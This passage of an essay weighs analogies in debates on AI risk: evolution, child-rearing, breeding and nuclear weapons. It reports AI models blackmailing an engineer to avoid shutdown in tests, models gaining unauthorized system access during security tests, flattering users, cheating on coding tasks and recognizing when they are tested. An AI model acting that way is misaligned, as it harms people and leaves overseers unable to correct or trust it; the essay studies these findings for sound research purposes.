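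Barnett allows some exceptions. People may use analogies to explain a new concept or evoke a picture, as long as nobody counts them as arguments. They may also cite a case as one example in a reference class if they have searched for all the relevant examples, not just the ones that suit them. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had already collected reference classes for catastrophes caused by superhuman AI, which to his knowledge nobody had tried before.

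This last exception has the reference class problem again. Animals raised at home look safe if we count each animal, because dogs far outnumber chimpanzees, but they look less safe if we count each species once.

### Parables and evidence

In November 2025 Barnett returned to the subject with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

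Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book has parables where it should have evidence. The chapter on why to expect misalignment includes a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink. They found almost no research on real AI systems in the chapter. The book's online appendix does list real cases, such as models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users. Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do these things too, so the cases are better evidence that AIs have human drives than that they have the alien ones Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

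They also say that no observation could count against the book's theory. Yudkowsky and Soares treat misbehavior as support for it, but they attribute a chatbot's friendly talk to its training. This is a serious objection, but it isn't about analogies, and it would still apply without the parables. The same is true of Clara Collier's criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book's thesis seems "selectively permeable to evidence". She pointed out that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand and concluded that its values would go wrong. He now draws the same conclusion from the fact that they don't design it by hand.

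A claim can hold up without the parables used to illustrate it. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by a writer who signs as S.K., calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors "an unfortunate quirk" and restates most of the book's argument in a few sentences. It reduces one chapter to the claim that an AI's goals will at best match what its training reinforced, not what its developers wanted. S.K.'s example is a version of ChatGPT whose training favored flattery, even though OpenAI's rules for its models forbid it. Researchers can check that kind of claim without the parables. But the example supports only the modest claim that training can reinforce the wrong thing, not the much stronger claim that everyone will die.

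Barnett and colleagues use analogies themselves. They compare people who distrust a friendly chatbot to someone who suspects a coworker of poisoning homemade cookies. They call human learning a "more accurate analogy" for AI training than evolution, and note that people who grow up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. To show that AI need not jump from harmless to unstoppable, they point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world.

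Microsoft shows that something can have an intermediate amount of power. But the argument is that people will be able to notice and correct problems while AI is at that stage, which depends on how long the stage lasts and whether the problems are visible. Yudkowsky and Soares have an analogy for the opposite view, in which enslaved dragons wait until they are fully grown and then roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist. The objection is fair, but the analogy illustrates the worry that an AI might behave well only while it is too weak to do otherwise, and Microsoft isn't evidence against that.

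### The charge of dueling analogies

Barnett's question about the retriever is an example of a more general objection, the charge of dueling analogies. According to this objection, every analogy about AI has a rival that fits about as well and supports the opposite conclusion, and people who disagree have no shared way to choose between the two. If both claims are true, an analogy gives us no reason to believe its conclusion, because an opponent could just as easily have offered the rival.

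Both sides of the AI debate have objected to arguments from analogy. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which proposes a route but leaves the user to drive. Yudkowsky replied that such comparisons lead to "reference class tennis", because there are endless comparisons to choose from and everyone prefers a different one. He preferred to discuss what a specific design would do. One reader objected that declaring a subject unsuitable for reference classes is also a way of winning the game. In 2024 Barnett made much the same complaint about analogies used by Yudkowsky and others who worry about AI.

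There is certainly no shortage of rivals. Matthijs Maas's survey *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, and it is easy to find pairs that point in opposite directions:

| Question | One analogy | A rival |
|---|---|---|
| Will a friendly AI stay friendly as it gets stronger? | chimpanzee | golden retriever |
| Will it have the goals its developers intended? | human evolution | learning within a lifetime |
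| Will people get several chances to fix mistakes? | dragons | Microsoft |
| Will it act on its own? | an alien species | Google Maps |
| Will it wipe us out? | earlier human species, all now extinct | earlier predictions of human extinction, all wrong |

### What to use instead

In the discussion of Barnett's essay, David Manheim, who also works on AI risk, objected that Barnett had not offered a real alternative. Manheim agreed that a working theory of how language models think would be better than analogies, but said that nobody has one and that future systems are even harder to analyze. This is true, but the lack of a theory doesn't make a weak analogy evidence. If we have neither a theory nor a good comparison, we should be very unsure.

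Barnett's essay included a picture of the future that he called a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. Another critic thought this language made readers think of children. Barnett replied that he had made the picture evocative on purpose and had not offered it as an argument. Manheim objected that extrapolation without an explicit model amounts to "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", because it rests on informal human reasoning, which is itself rooted in metaphor.

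Suppose some measure of AI's abilities has gone from 1 to 2 to 4 in successive years. If it keeps rising by 2 a year, it will reach 14 in five years, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 128. The three numbers fit doubling better, but we need some idea of what is driving the growth to know whether the doubling will continue. Despite Manheim's objection, today's language models are still a much closer source than chimpanzees for an argument about tomorrow's models.

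*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) goes further and argues that we now know enough about AI to drop broad analogies altogether. Once we have direct knowledge of something, an analogy to it adds nothing, which philosophers call screening off. For example, most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, but it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine from that fact when we have direct estimates. If nothing familiar is similar enough to AI, the essay concludes, we should do without an analogy, just as someone learning how rockets move in space has to accept that nothing in daily life moves that way.

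This argument is convincing for current chatbots. If we want to know whether a chatbot flatters people, we can test it, and a comparison with salespeople adds nothing. But the casualty estimates are about the war being debated, while tests on current models are about different systems from the ones that worry people most. The tests make the chimpanzee analogy redundant only if their results carry over to much more capable systems, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

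Analogies can also help people find out where they disagree. RobertM, a commenter on Barnett's essay, argued that they do this very quickly because they pack a lot of information into a few words. If one person compares AI to a child and another compares it to a chimpanzee, they may discover within a minute that they disagree about whether good training is enough. This helps only if they then stop exchanging analogies and discuss training.

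Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested presenting your own analogy alongside a plausible rival and explaining why you prefer one or place AI somewhere between them. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* similarly collects points for and against each analogy. But people can choose a weak rival. Leong thought Cotra's interview had handled this well because it also discussed the view of AI as a tool like Google Maps. Barnett replied that the best-informed optimists don't think of AI that way. It would be fairer to let an opponent choose the rival.

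### Whether a test can rank the rivals

Rival analogies are not a problem in themselves. Rats and mice were rival models for how aflatoxins affect people, and toxicologists found good reasons to prefer the rat. So the charge of dueling analogies depends on its second claim, that the people who disagree have no way to choose between the analogies.

People who argue by analogy often give reasons for choosing one analogy over another. Cotra rejected the comparison with Google Maps because people decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to make it do that, whereas nobody writes an AI system's behavior this way. Barnett and colleagues prefer human learning to evolution because gradient descent and human learning both act directly on the network that produces behavior, while natural selection acts only on genes. Judges also give such reasons. After one compared training AI on books to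 teaching schoolchildren to write, another called the analogy "inapt" because one person could use the resulting product to generate countless competing works, according to Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*. These reasons may be wrong, but each is about something that produces the feature the analogy is used to predict, and an opponent can check it.

We can compare the chimpanzee and the retriever in the same way. A chimpanzee can be dangerous even after a good upbringing. In 2009, one that had lived with a Connecticut family since infancy mauled a family friend. Retrievers also get a good upbringing, but they come from many generations of dogs bred for temperament. An experiment with foxes suggests how much this breeding matters. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding the tamest foxes in each generation, giving them little human contact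 and no training. By the tenth generation, about 18% of the pups were eager for human company and behaved much like dogs.

Training an AI could resemble either breeding a retriever or raising a chimpanzee. It resembles breeding in that a neural network starts out with random values and no inherited temperament, and developers then adjust those values toward the behavior they want. But developers usually train a chatbot to predict an enormous amount of human writing before they train it to be helpful. If the first stage leaves it with tendencies that nobody chose, and the second stage only hides them, the chimpanzee is the better comparison. Researchers can look for evidence of this by testing whether a model's good behavior continues in unfamiliar situations and when nothing indicates that it is being observed.

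The retriever analogy is also weak on whether mistakes can be corrected. A vicious dog might bite someone, but its breeder could then choose other dogs for the next litter. Developers may not get that chance with an AI system more powerful than they are. Someone could therefore reasonably prefer the retriever as a guide to whether training can produce a friendly AI, and the chimpanzee as a guide to what happens if it doesn't.

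The charge succeeds only if there are two analogies that no test of this kind can rank. Both would have to fit AI equally well in everything that produced their opposite outcomes, and nothing we could learn about AI would favor one over the other. Showing that each side can cite an animal as an analogy is not enough.

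## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

Natural selection favored genes that left more copies of themselves, and it produced people who mostly want other things. Many people who worry about AI conclude that a system trained on one objective may also come to want something else. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their critics have answered it in some technical detail. The debate is therefore detailed enough to ask fairly precisely what caused the mismatch in humans and whether AI training has a counterpart to that cause.

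### What the argument claims

Our ancestors were often short of energy, and those who liked sweet things such as ripe fruit tended to leave more descendants, so people inherited a taste for sweetness. For a long time, sweet foods provided energy. Then chemists made sucralose, which is sweet but provides practically no energy, and people buy it for that reason. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* retells this example from the book, although the reviewer thinks the comparison with evolution "may obfuscate more than it reveals".

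Evolution and AI training supposedly share a mechanism in which optimizing for an outcome does not by itself create a desire for it. An animal that likes sweetness and an animal that wants energy will eat the same fruit, so selection favors them equally. Gradient descent has the same limitation because it changes a network's parameters according to the error in the network's outputs. If one network gives good answers because it wants to help and another gives the same answers because it wants a high score, their errors are equal, so training does nothing to turn the second into the first.

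The difference shows up later, when a more capable creature has options that did not exist during training, and it is hard to predict. Someone who knew only what selection favored would not have guessed that people would love ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Barnett and colleagues discuss both of these examples from the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not require AI to be selfish. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, discusses a different argument from evolution, that intelligent aliens would probably be competitive and hungry for power because natural selection is ruthless. Optimists reply that AI is not comparable to evolved aliens in this respect. They may be right, but Yudkowsky and Soares need only the claim that AI will end up with desires its developers did not choose.

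### Possible, likely or nearly certain

People draw at least three conclusions from evolution: that training can produce unintended goals, that it probably will, and that it almost certainly will. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the last, writing that the preferences of a mature AI are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however its developers trained it.

We no longer need evolution to show that training can produce a system that pursues something other than its intended goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in a video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. The program may not have wanted anything, but it had learned to pursue something other than the coin.

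The claim that unintended goals are likely depends on how probable it is that AI training works like natural selection in the relevant way. In the simple model from earlier, a 0.3 probability of a shared mechanism gave unintended goals a probability of 0.44. For the probability of unintended goals to reach 0.95 under the same assumptions, the probability of a shared mechanism would have to be about 0.94.

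We would also have to know that the mechanism hardly ever fails, and the human species is only one case. By Laplace's rule of succession, one success in one trial gives a probability of 2/3 that the next trial succeeds. Defenders of the analogy could add other species as cases, since moths don't want to spread their genes either. But moths can't have desires about genes, so they are weak evidence about a system that can understand its training objective.

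The size of the departure also matters. People's desires for food, sex and children have so far spread human genes very successfully, and there are now more than eight billion of us. This may not last, because birth rates in more than half of the world's countries are now too low to replace the population. An AI that had drifted from its objective only as far as people had by 1900 would be flawed but useful. The argument holds only if the drift keeps growing as the AI becomes more capable.

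Even if AIs were nearly certain to develop unintended goals, it would take a further argument to show that they would cause human extinction. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. Human desires are evidence about the first question at most.

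### A small genome and a large network

The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each one of four possible letters, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, too many for natural selection to have set one by one through the genome. Selection instead shaped how brains learn and what they find rewarding, and each person's experience determined the remaining detail.

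Barnett and colleagues compare human evolution to training a program that then trains a neural network. It would not be surprising if the network had quirks that nobody could have predicted from the outer program's objective. But AI developers train the network itself, and gradient descent can adjust every parameter. This is like being able to alter every connection in a child's brain each time the child does something wrong.

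This difference is critical because the indirect route through the genome is part of the reason people's desires have so little to do with spreading genes. Without that route, a trained network's behavior should match its objective much more closely, at least in situations like those in training. This makes unintended goals less likely, and near certainty that they will arise much harder to defend.

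Defenders can reply that fine control over parameters does not give developers fine control over motives. Gradient descent can change any parameter, but it computes the changes from the network's outputs. The helpful network and the one that wants a high score still do equally well in training. I think this reply works, but it saves only part of the analogy. Selection faced two obstacles, the narrow genome and the fact that different desires can produce the same behavior, and AI developers face only the second.

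### Newly raised or deployed

The evolution argument is often framed as being about deployment. In this version, natural selection trained humans on the savanna, and their behavior stopped serving the original objective once they had supermarkets and contraception. An AI might similarly behave well in training and badly after release.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that people today grew up in the modern world, not on the savanna. A child who loves ice cream learned to love it by eating it. So the story compares two sets of learners who had different experiences. If a company trained one chatbot on legal documents and another on song lyrics, we wouldn't describe the second as the first with changed goals.

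This difference weakens the claim about sudden change more than the others do. If Pope is right, ice cream isn't an example of a finished mind that behaved one way in training and another way afterward. The video game is still an example, because the researchers stopped training the program before they moved the coin.

Natural selection shaped a liking for sweet tastes that newborns already have, and this liking did not change when the human environment did. We could say that selection produced a reward system rather than a set of values. The closest counterpart in AI would be a system that keeps learning after its release, guided by a reward that its developers fixed beforehand. The sucralose example is still some evidence about that kind of system, but it is much weaker evidence about a chatbot whose parameters stay the same after training.

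### Watching and correcting

Natural selection has no foresight, and nobody checked whether early humans were developing the right desires. AI developers, however, can test a model, find that it flatters people, and change the training. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept finding and fixing problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that correction works only before an AI is powerful enough to resist it. Whatever the developers have done by then has to keep working, because they won't get a second attempt. How much this matters depends partly on how different the last correctable system is from the first uncorrectable one. If the difference is large, tests on the earlier system are a poor guide to the later one.

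Human capabilities seem to have jumped in this way. Our ancestors' technology changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, and then civilization appeared within a few thousand. Some people expect AI to make a similar leap in capability that causes its alignment training to stop working. They call this a sharp left turn.

Pope argues that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. At two small updates a second, which he considers conservative, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years, while selection makes one adjustment per generation. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Once people could teach their children even one ten-thousandth of what they had learned, knowledge built up roughly 100,000 times as fast as selection could add it.

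AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model directly, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result and keeping one small adjustment. Some researchers have tried methods that nest one learning process inside another, and one such method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner process as in the outer one. Others later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

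So the human leap is not a reason to expect a similar one in AI. Pope accepts that AI could still improve very quickly if AI systems did the research, but he expects a smaller jump than the human one and thinks developers could study it in advance. That seems plausible, though a series of modest jumps could also leave people unable to correct a system.

Developers can correct only what they notice, and noticing may be getting harder. Anthropic's interpretability team, which tries to understand what goes on inside the company's Claude models, found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

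Developers can also notice a problem without fixing it. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models.

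Correction therefore makes bad outcomes much less likely while AI systems are weak enough to correct. How much it weakens the claim that bad outcomes are nearly certain depends on whether what developers learn from those systems still holds for stronger ones. We can't settle that by looking at human evolution, because nobody was correcting early humans.

### Human concepts in the training data

Selection could hardly have given early humans a desire to spread their genes. They had no concept of genes, and nobody described natural selection in any detail until the nineteenth century, so no early human had such a desire for selection to favor. Feedback was also very slow, so people couldn't learn from how many great-grandchildren they had.

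A language model is different because developers train it on millions of descriptions of honesty, cruelty and broken promises before they train it to be helpful, and it can usually distinguish them. When developers then reward honest answers, training can strengthen a representation of honesty that the network already has. I think this difference weakens the analogy more than any other, because it removes a large part of the explanation for what happened to humans.

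The defenders reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. Con artists understand very well what their victims value. Evolutionary biologists have the concept of genetic fitness but don't try to have as many children as possible.

Biologists can understand genetic fitness without pursuing it, which shows that having the concept of a goal isn't enough to make someone adopt it. But biologists acquired their desires long before they learned about genetic fitness, and nothing afterward rewarded them for pursuing it. Developers reward a model after it has the concept of the intended goal. This difference makes unintended goals less likely, but it doesn't make them unlikely.

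Human writing also contains many bad examples, some of them about AI. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation where an AI could sabotage someone's research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The paper's explanation is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts like an AI in science fiction. That is a real form of misalignment, but it comes from the training data and has no counterpart in evolution.

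### Learning within a lifetime

Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare AI training with how a person learns, because both act directly on the network that produces behavior. Unlike evolution, both also involve picking up concepts from other people. There is also much more evidence about how people learn, because billions of people have grown up in thousands of cultures, while our species evolved only once.

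The projected feature is that learners end up with roughly the values their teachers meant them to have. But children may do so partly because of an inborn wish for approval, which a language model lacks. If a snake had human intelligence and grew up in a loving family, we would not expect it to turn out like the family's human child. Some children with ordinary upbringings also grow into adults who care very little about anyone else.

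The comparison is also slightly circular. Human values are whatever humans learned, so it isn't very informative that humans learned them. A better comparison is between what parents tried to teach and what their children came to believe. Parents pass on their language and religion fairly well, and their views about music less well.

Human learning also supports the mechanism that Yudkowsky and Soares propose. The brain's reward signals shape what we want, but most of us don't want the signals themselves. Nearly all parents would refuse to press a button that would give them endless pleasure and kill their child, because they love the child, even though reward helped produce that love. So evolution and human learning are both evidence that training for something doesn't by itself make the learner want it.

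The comparisons with evolution and with human learning differ on how predictable the resulting desires are. It would have been very hard to predict from natural selection that people would want ice cream, but it is easy to predict that a girl who grows up happily with dogs won't want a world without them. Someone who accepts the comparison with human learning should therefore still expect a trained AI to want something other than its reward, but should also expect the developers to have a fair idea of what it will be.

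### Selective breeding

Other critics of the evolution argument prefer to compare AI training with selective breeding. A breeder has a purpose, watches the animals, and changes the selection when something goes wrong. The breeder therefore corresponds to the AI developers, who have no counterpart in natural selection. Breeding also has a good record of shaping temperament, as shown by dogs and the foxes bred for tameness in a Soviet experiment.

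Selective breeding also has side effects. Breeders selected chickens for fast growth and got birds that often struggle to carry their own weight. They selected collies for herding sheep, and some herd children. Such effects are usually modest and visible, and breeders can select against them. If AI training is like breeding, we should expect developers to get roughly the traits they measure, with some surprises among the traits they don't measure.

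But breeding, like natural selection, works through the genome, so it is less precise than gradient descent. Animals also can't learn what the breeder values by reading about it. Both differences suggest that AI developers should do better than breeders.

The best reply from the other side is that no dog has ever understood that it was being selectively bred. If dogs knew that only friendly ones would have puppies, an unfriendly one that wanted puppies could act friendly. Language models can read about how developers test them, and some can tell when a test is under way. Breeding is therefore reasonable evidence about animals that don't understand the selection, but weak evidence about a system that does. This difference weakens the case that AI will be safe, much as human concepts weaken the case that it won't be.

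### What alignment training has done so far

People use all these analogies to try to predict how far good behavior will extend beyond the situations in training. Researchers can measure this in current models.

Kutasov and colleagues began with tests in which a model could do something clearly wrong to achieve its goal. In one, an AI learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could try blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of such tests on average. After the researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, that rate fell only to 15%.

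They then rewrote the training examples so that the AI in them reasoned about its values as well as acting on them. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much text lowered it to about 1%. Finally, they tried examples less like the test, in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The AI faces no temptation itself in these examples, yet they worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios while using one twenty-eighth of the text.

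| Training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none added | – | 22% |
| similar scenarios, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| the same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

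The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations very different from the tests, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail.

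These results can support both sides. Good behavior that stays close to the training scenarios is what we'd expect if training installs habits rather than the values behind them. But explaining the reasons for the right action worked much better than giving examples of it. Natural selection had no way to explain reasons, so in this respect training looks more like bringing up a child.

Another experiment found that fixes can carry over fairly well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents did better than 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.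 But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about faults that nobody has noticed.

Lindsey gave a less encouraging account in December 2026, about seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This fits the modest 22% to 15% result better than the 1% result. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best on a particular set of tests, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. Kutasov and colleagues also warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

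### How far the direct evidence replaces the analogy

Pope argues that once we know why something happened in evolution, and that the cause is absent from AI development, evolution shouldn't affect our forecasts at all. He imagines a car company run by insane clowns, whose cars explode because the hubcaps are landmines. Other carmakers can ignore the explosions, since they don't use landmines.

Pope's argument is good on the sudden leap in human abilities, where he can point to a specific cause. It is weaker on goals. The narrow genome and the missing concepts explain a good deal of what happened to human desires, and AI training has neither problem. But part of the explanation is also that different motives can produce the same behavior, and AI training still has this problem.

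Test results make the analogy almost redundant for current models. In those tests, one training method left the rate at 15% and another brought it to 1%, which counts against the claim that training methods make no difference, at least for the behavior of today's models.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about later ones. These views are consistent if he doubts that the good results will carry over to them.

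A simple formula shows how much room that doubt leaves for an analogy. Let *t* be the probability that results from current models carry over to much more capable ones. Let *d* be the probability of seriously unintended goals if they do carry over, and *a* the probability we would give if we had to rely on analogies. The overall probability is

*td* + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *d* is 0.05. Someone who finds the evolution analogy persuasive puts *a* at 0.44, and someone who doesn't puts it at 0.2. If *t* is 0.7, their final estimates are about 0.17 and 0.10. If *t* is 0.3, they are about 0.32 and 0.16. The analogy matters less as *t* rises, and not at all when *t* is 1. In this example, the two people would get closer to agreement by studying whether test results carry over from weaker models to stronger ones than by arguing about human evolution.

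### Observations that would favor each source

Evolution, human learning and breeding lead us to expect different things from AI systems, so further evidence could favor one over the others.

| If AI training is most like | we should see | and should be surprised by |
|---|---|---|
| natural selection | goals that nobody could have guessed from the objective or the data, and that diverge further as models improve | more capable models that carry good behavior further after the same training |
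| learning within a lifetime | failures that resemble human ones, and reasons that carry further than examples | strange goals that appear despite consistent teaching |
| selective breeding | steady progress on traits that developers measure, with side effects elsewhere | large improvements in traits that nobody measured or selected for |

The advice experiment fits the analogy with human learning, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's record, which is good on blackmail but worse elsewhere, fits the analogy with breeding. The analogy with evolution differs most clearly from these two in its prediction that goals will diverge further as models become more capable, but there is little evidence about whether this happens. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods work at different scales. The 4.7-fold increase in model size in the experiment with AI agents is a small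 step compared with the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

Researchers could give the same alignment training to a series of models, each more capable than the last, and compare how they behave in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Suppose the weakest model misbehaves 5% of the time in familiar situations and 10% in unfamiliar ones. If the strongest model's rates are 1% and 15%, that would favor evolution as the better guide. If its rates are 1% and 2%, that would favor human learning, unless the strongest model had become better at recognizing tests. To rule that out, the researchers would have to look inside the model for signs that it had recognized the test, or find out how it behaves when nothing suggests a test.

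## How much one difference should count, with nuclear weapons as the example

Some differences between evolution and AI training weakened the evolution argument much more than others. We also have to judge how much each difference matters when comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and this has practical consequences because people use the comparison to argue for treaties, inspections and threats. Critics correctly point out that AI is software, has many peaceful uses and is built by private companies, but these facts are not enough to decide which nuclear lessons to give up.

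### Hume's rule

David Hume gave a simple answer in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), where the character Philo says that any difference between two cases weakens the evidence in proportion. If we have seen that blood circulates in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in others. If we had seen it only in frogs and fish, we would still strongly presume that it circulates in people. The inference from blood circulating in animals to sap circulating in plants is much weaker, and Philo notes that those who made it turned out to be wrong.

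The rule gives the right answer in all three cases, but it doesn't explain why. A fish's heart pumps blood around a single loop, through the gills and then the body. A human heart pumps it around two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. This difference doesn't matter if we use fish to infer that human blood circulates, but it undermines the inference that human blood passes through the heart once per circuit. No single measure of how similar people are to fish could give both answers.

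Philo is less strict about astronomy. When his opponent says that nobody has seen another earth move, Philo replies that the moon and Venus are other earths, and that we see them turn. Both differ from our planet in many ways that he doesn't mention. He also allows that new experiments can show a changed circumstance to be "of no moment". So Hume's rule is a sensible starting point when we don't know what produced an outcome, but we can improve on it once we find out.

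### Three questions about a difference

When the source has a feature that the target lacks, we can ask:

1. Did the feature help produce the outcome in the source?
2. Does the target have a substitute that would do the same job?
3. Does the feature's absence make the conclusion less likely or more likely?

The third question matters because some features of a source make the outcome less likely, as the cold in Antarctica does for microbial life. A target without such a feature is a better candidate for the outcome than the source was.

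A rough formula shows how unequal differences can be. Let *r* be the probability that the outcome in the source depended on the missing feature, and *s* the probability that the target has a substitute. The analogy survives the difference with probability 1 − *r*(1 − *s*). Ten independent differences, each with an *r* of 0.02 and no substitute, leave the analogy with a probability of about 0.82 of surviving. A single difference with an *r* of 0.9 and an *s* of 0.2 lowers that probability to 0.28. Hume's rule would be about right if every difference had the same *r*.

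### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language papers and reports, and then followed up their reference lists. The works fall into four problem areas:

| Problem area | A nuclear precedent | A lesson for AI |
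|---|---|---|
| early development of a technology | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | don't postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will protect a lead |
| international security | mutual assured destruction | rivals might deter each other by threatening sabotage |
| international institutions and agreements | the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | an international body could monitor AI |
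| domestic safety regulation | safety rules for nuclear power | developers should have to show that risks stay below a set limit |

The critics Hatz cites object that nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that companies and other non-state groups do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that AI is developing quickly and unpredictably.

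Hatz replies that several uses of the analogy don't require close similarity. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that people can use to describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings. Radical proposals from the 1940s also make radical proposals for AI easier to discuss. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities.

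The way Hatz selected the works favors this conclusion, because she left out those that made no recommendations for AI. A work by someone who studied the nuclear case and found nothing in it to recommend for AI would not be among the 43. The review is better evidence about how people use the analogy than about how often it works.

Hatz seems right about the concepts and the radical proposals, but a warning is a kind of prediction. On one account she reports, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. This is a lesson for AI only if countries would object to a similar AI treaty for the same reason. They probably would, since a country can resent permanent inferiority in software as much as in bombs. So the warning depends on rival governments having closely similar motives in both cases, even if the technologies differ in many ways.

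One difference between AI and nuclear weapons strengthens the lesson about secrecy. Soviet spies passed on secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. If secrecy failed to protect the American lead in nuclear weapons, it is even less likely to protect a lead in AI, unless companies guard their models better than Los Alamos guarded the bomb.

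### Limiting who can build it

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to produce. Governments restrict these materials and the equipment for making them, and only nine countries have the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, proposes treating advanced AI chips as governments treat enriched uranium. It argues that the amount of computing power largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of nuclear material influences the size of an explosion.

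We should first check how much these restrictions explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Japan has tonnes of plutonium and no bomb, so scarcity can't be the only reason. Alliances and domestic politics matter too. Even if AI chips were exactly like uranium, controlling them might achieve less than we'd expect from the small number of nuclear powers.

One difference from nuclear weapons makes AI easier to control. Many countries have uranium ore, but in 2023 only three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, could make the most advanced chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). This may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. The paper also cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's progress.

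AI is harder to control because software is easy to copy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training a model to enriching uranium, but points out that chips carry out the process rather than go through it. In that respect, they are more like centrifuges than uranium. Every bomb needs its own uranium, even if its makers stole the design, whereas a copied model needs no further training and takes far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

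Scarce chips can therefore limit who trains the most advanced models, but they can do little to limit who uses a model after its weights leak. The largest models take up terabytes, which may make theft a little easier to notice.

The other two differences matter less here. AI chips have many harmless uses, so restricting them hurts more civilian users than restricting highly enriched uranium, which few civilians need. But a country that can't get the chips still can't use them for training. The fact that private companies develop AI also makes little difference, since they depend on the same few chip manufacturers as everyone else.

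### Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

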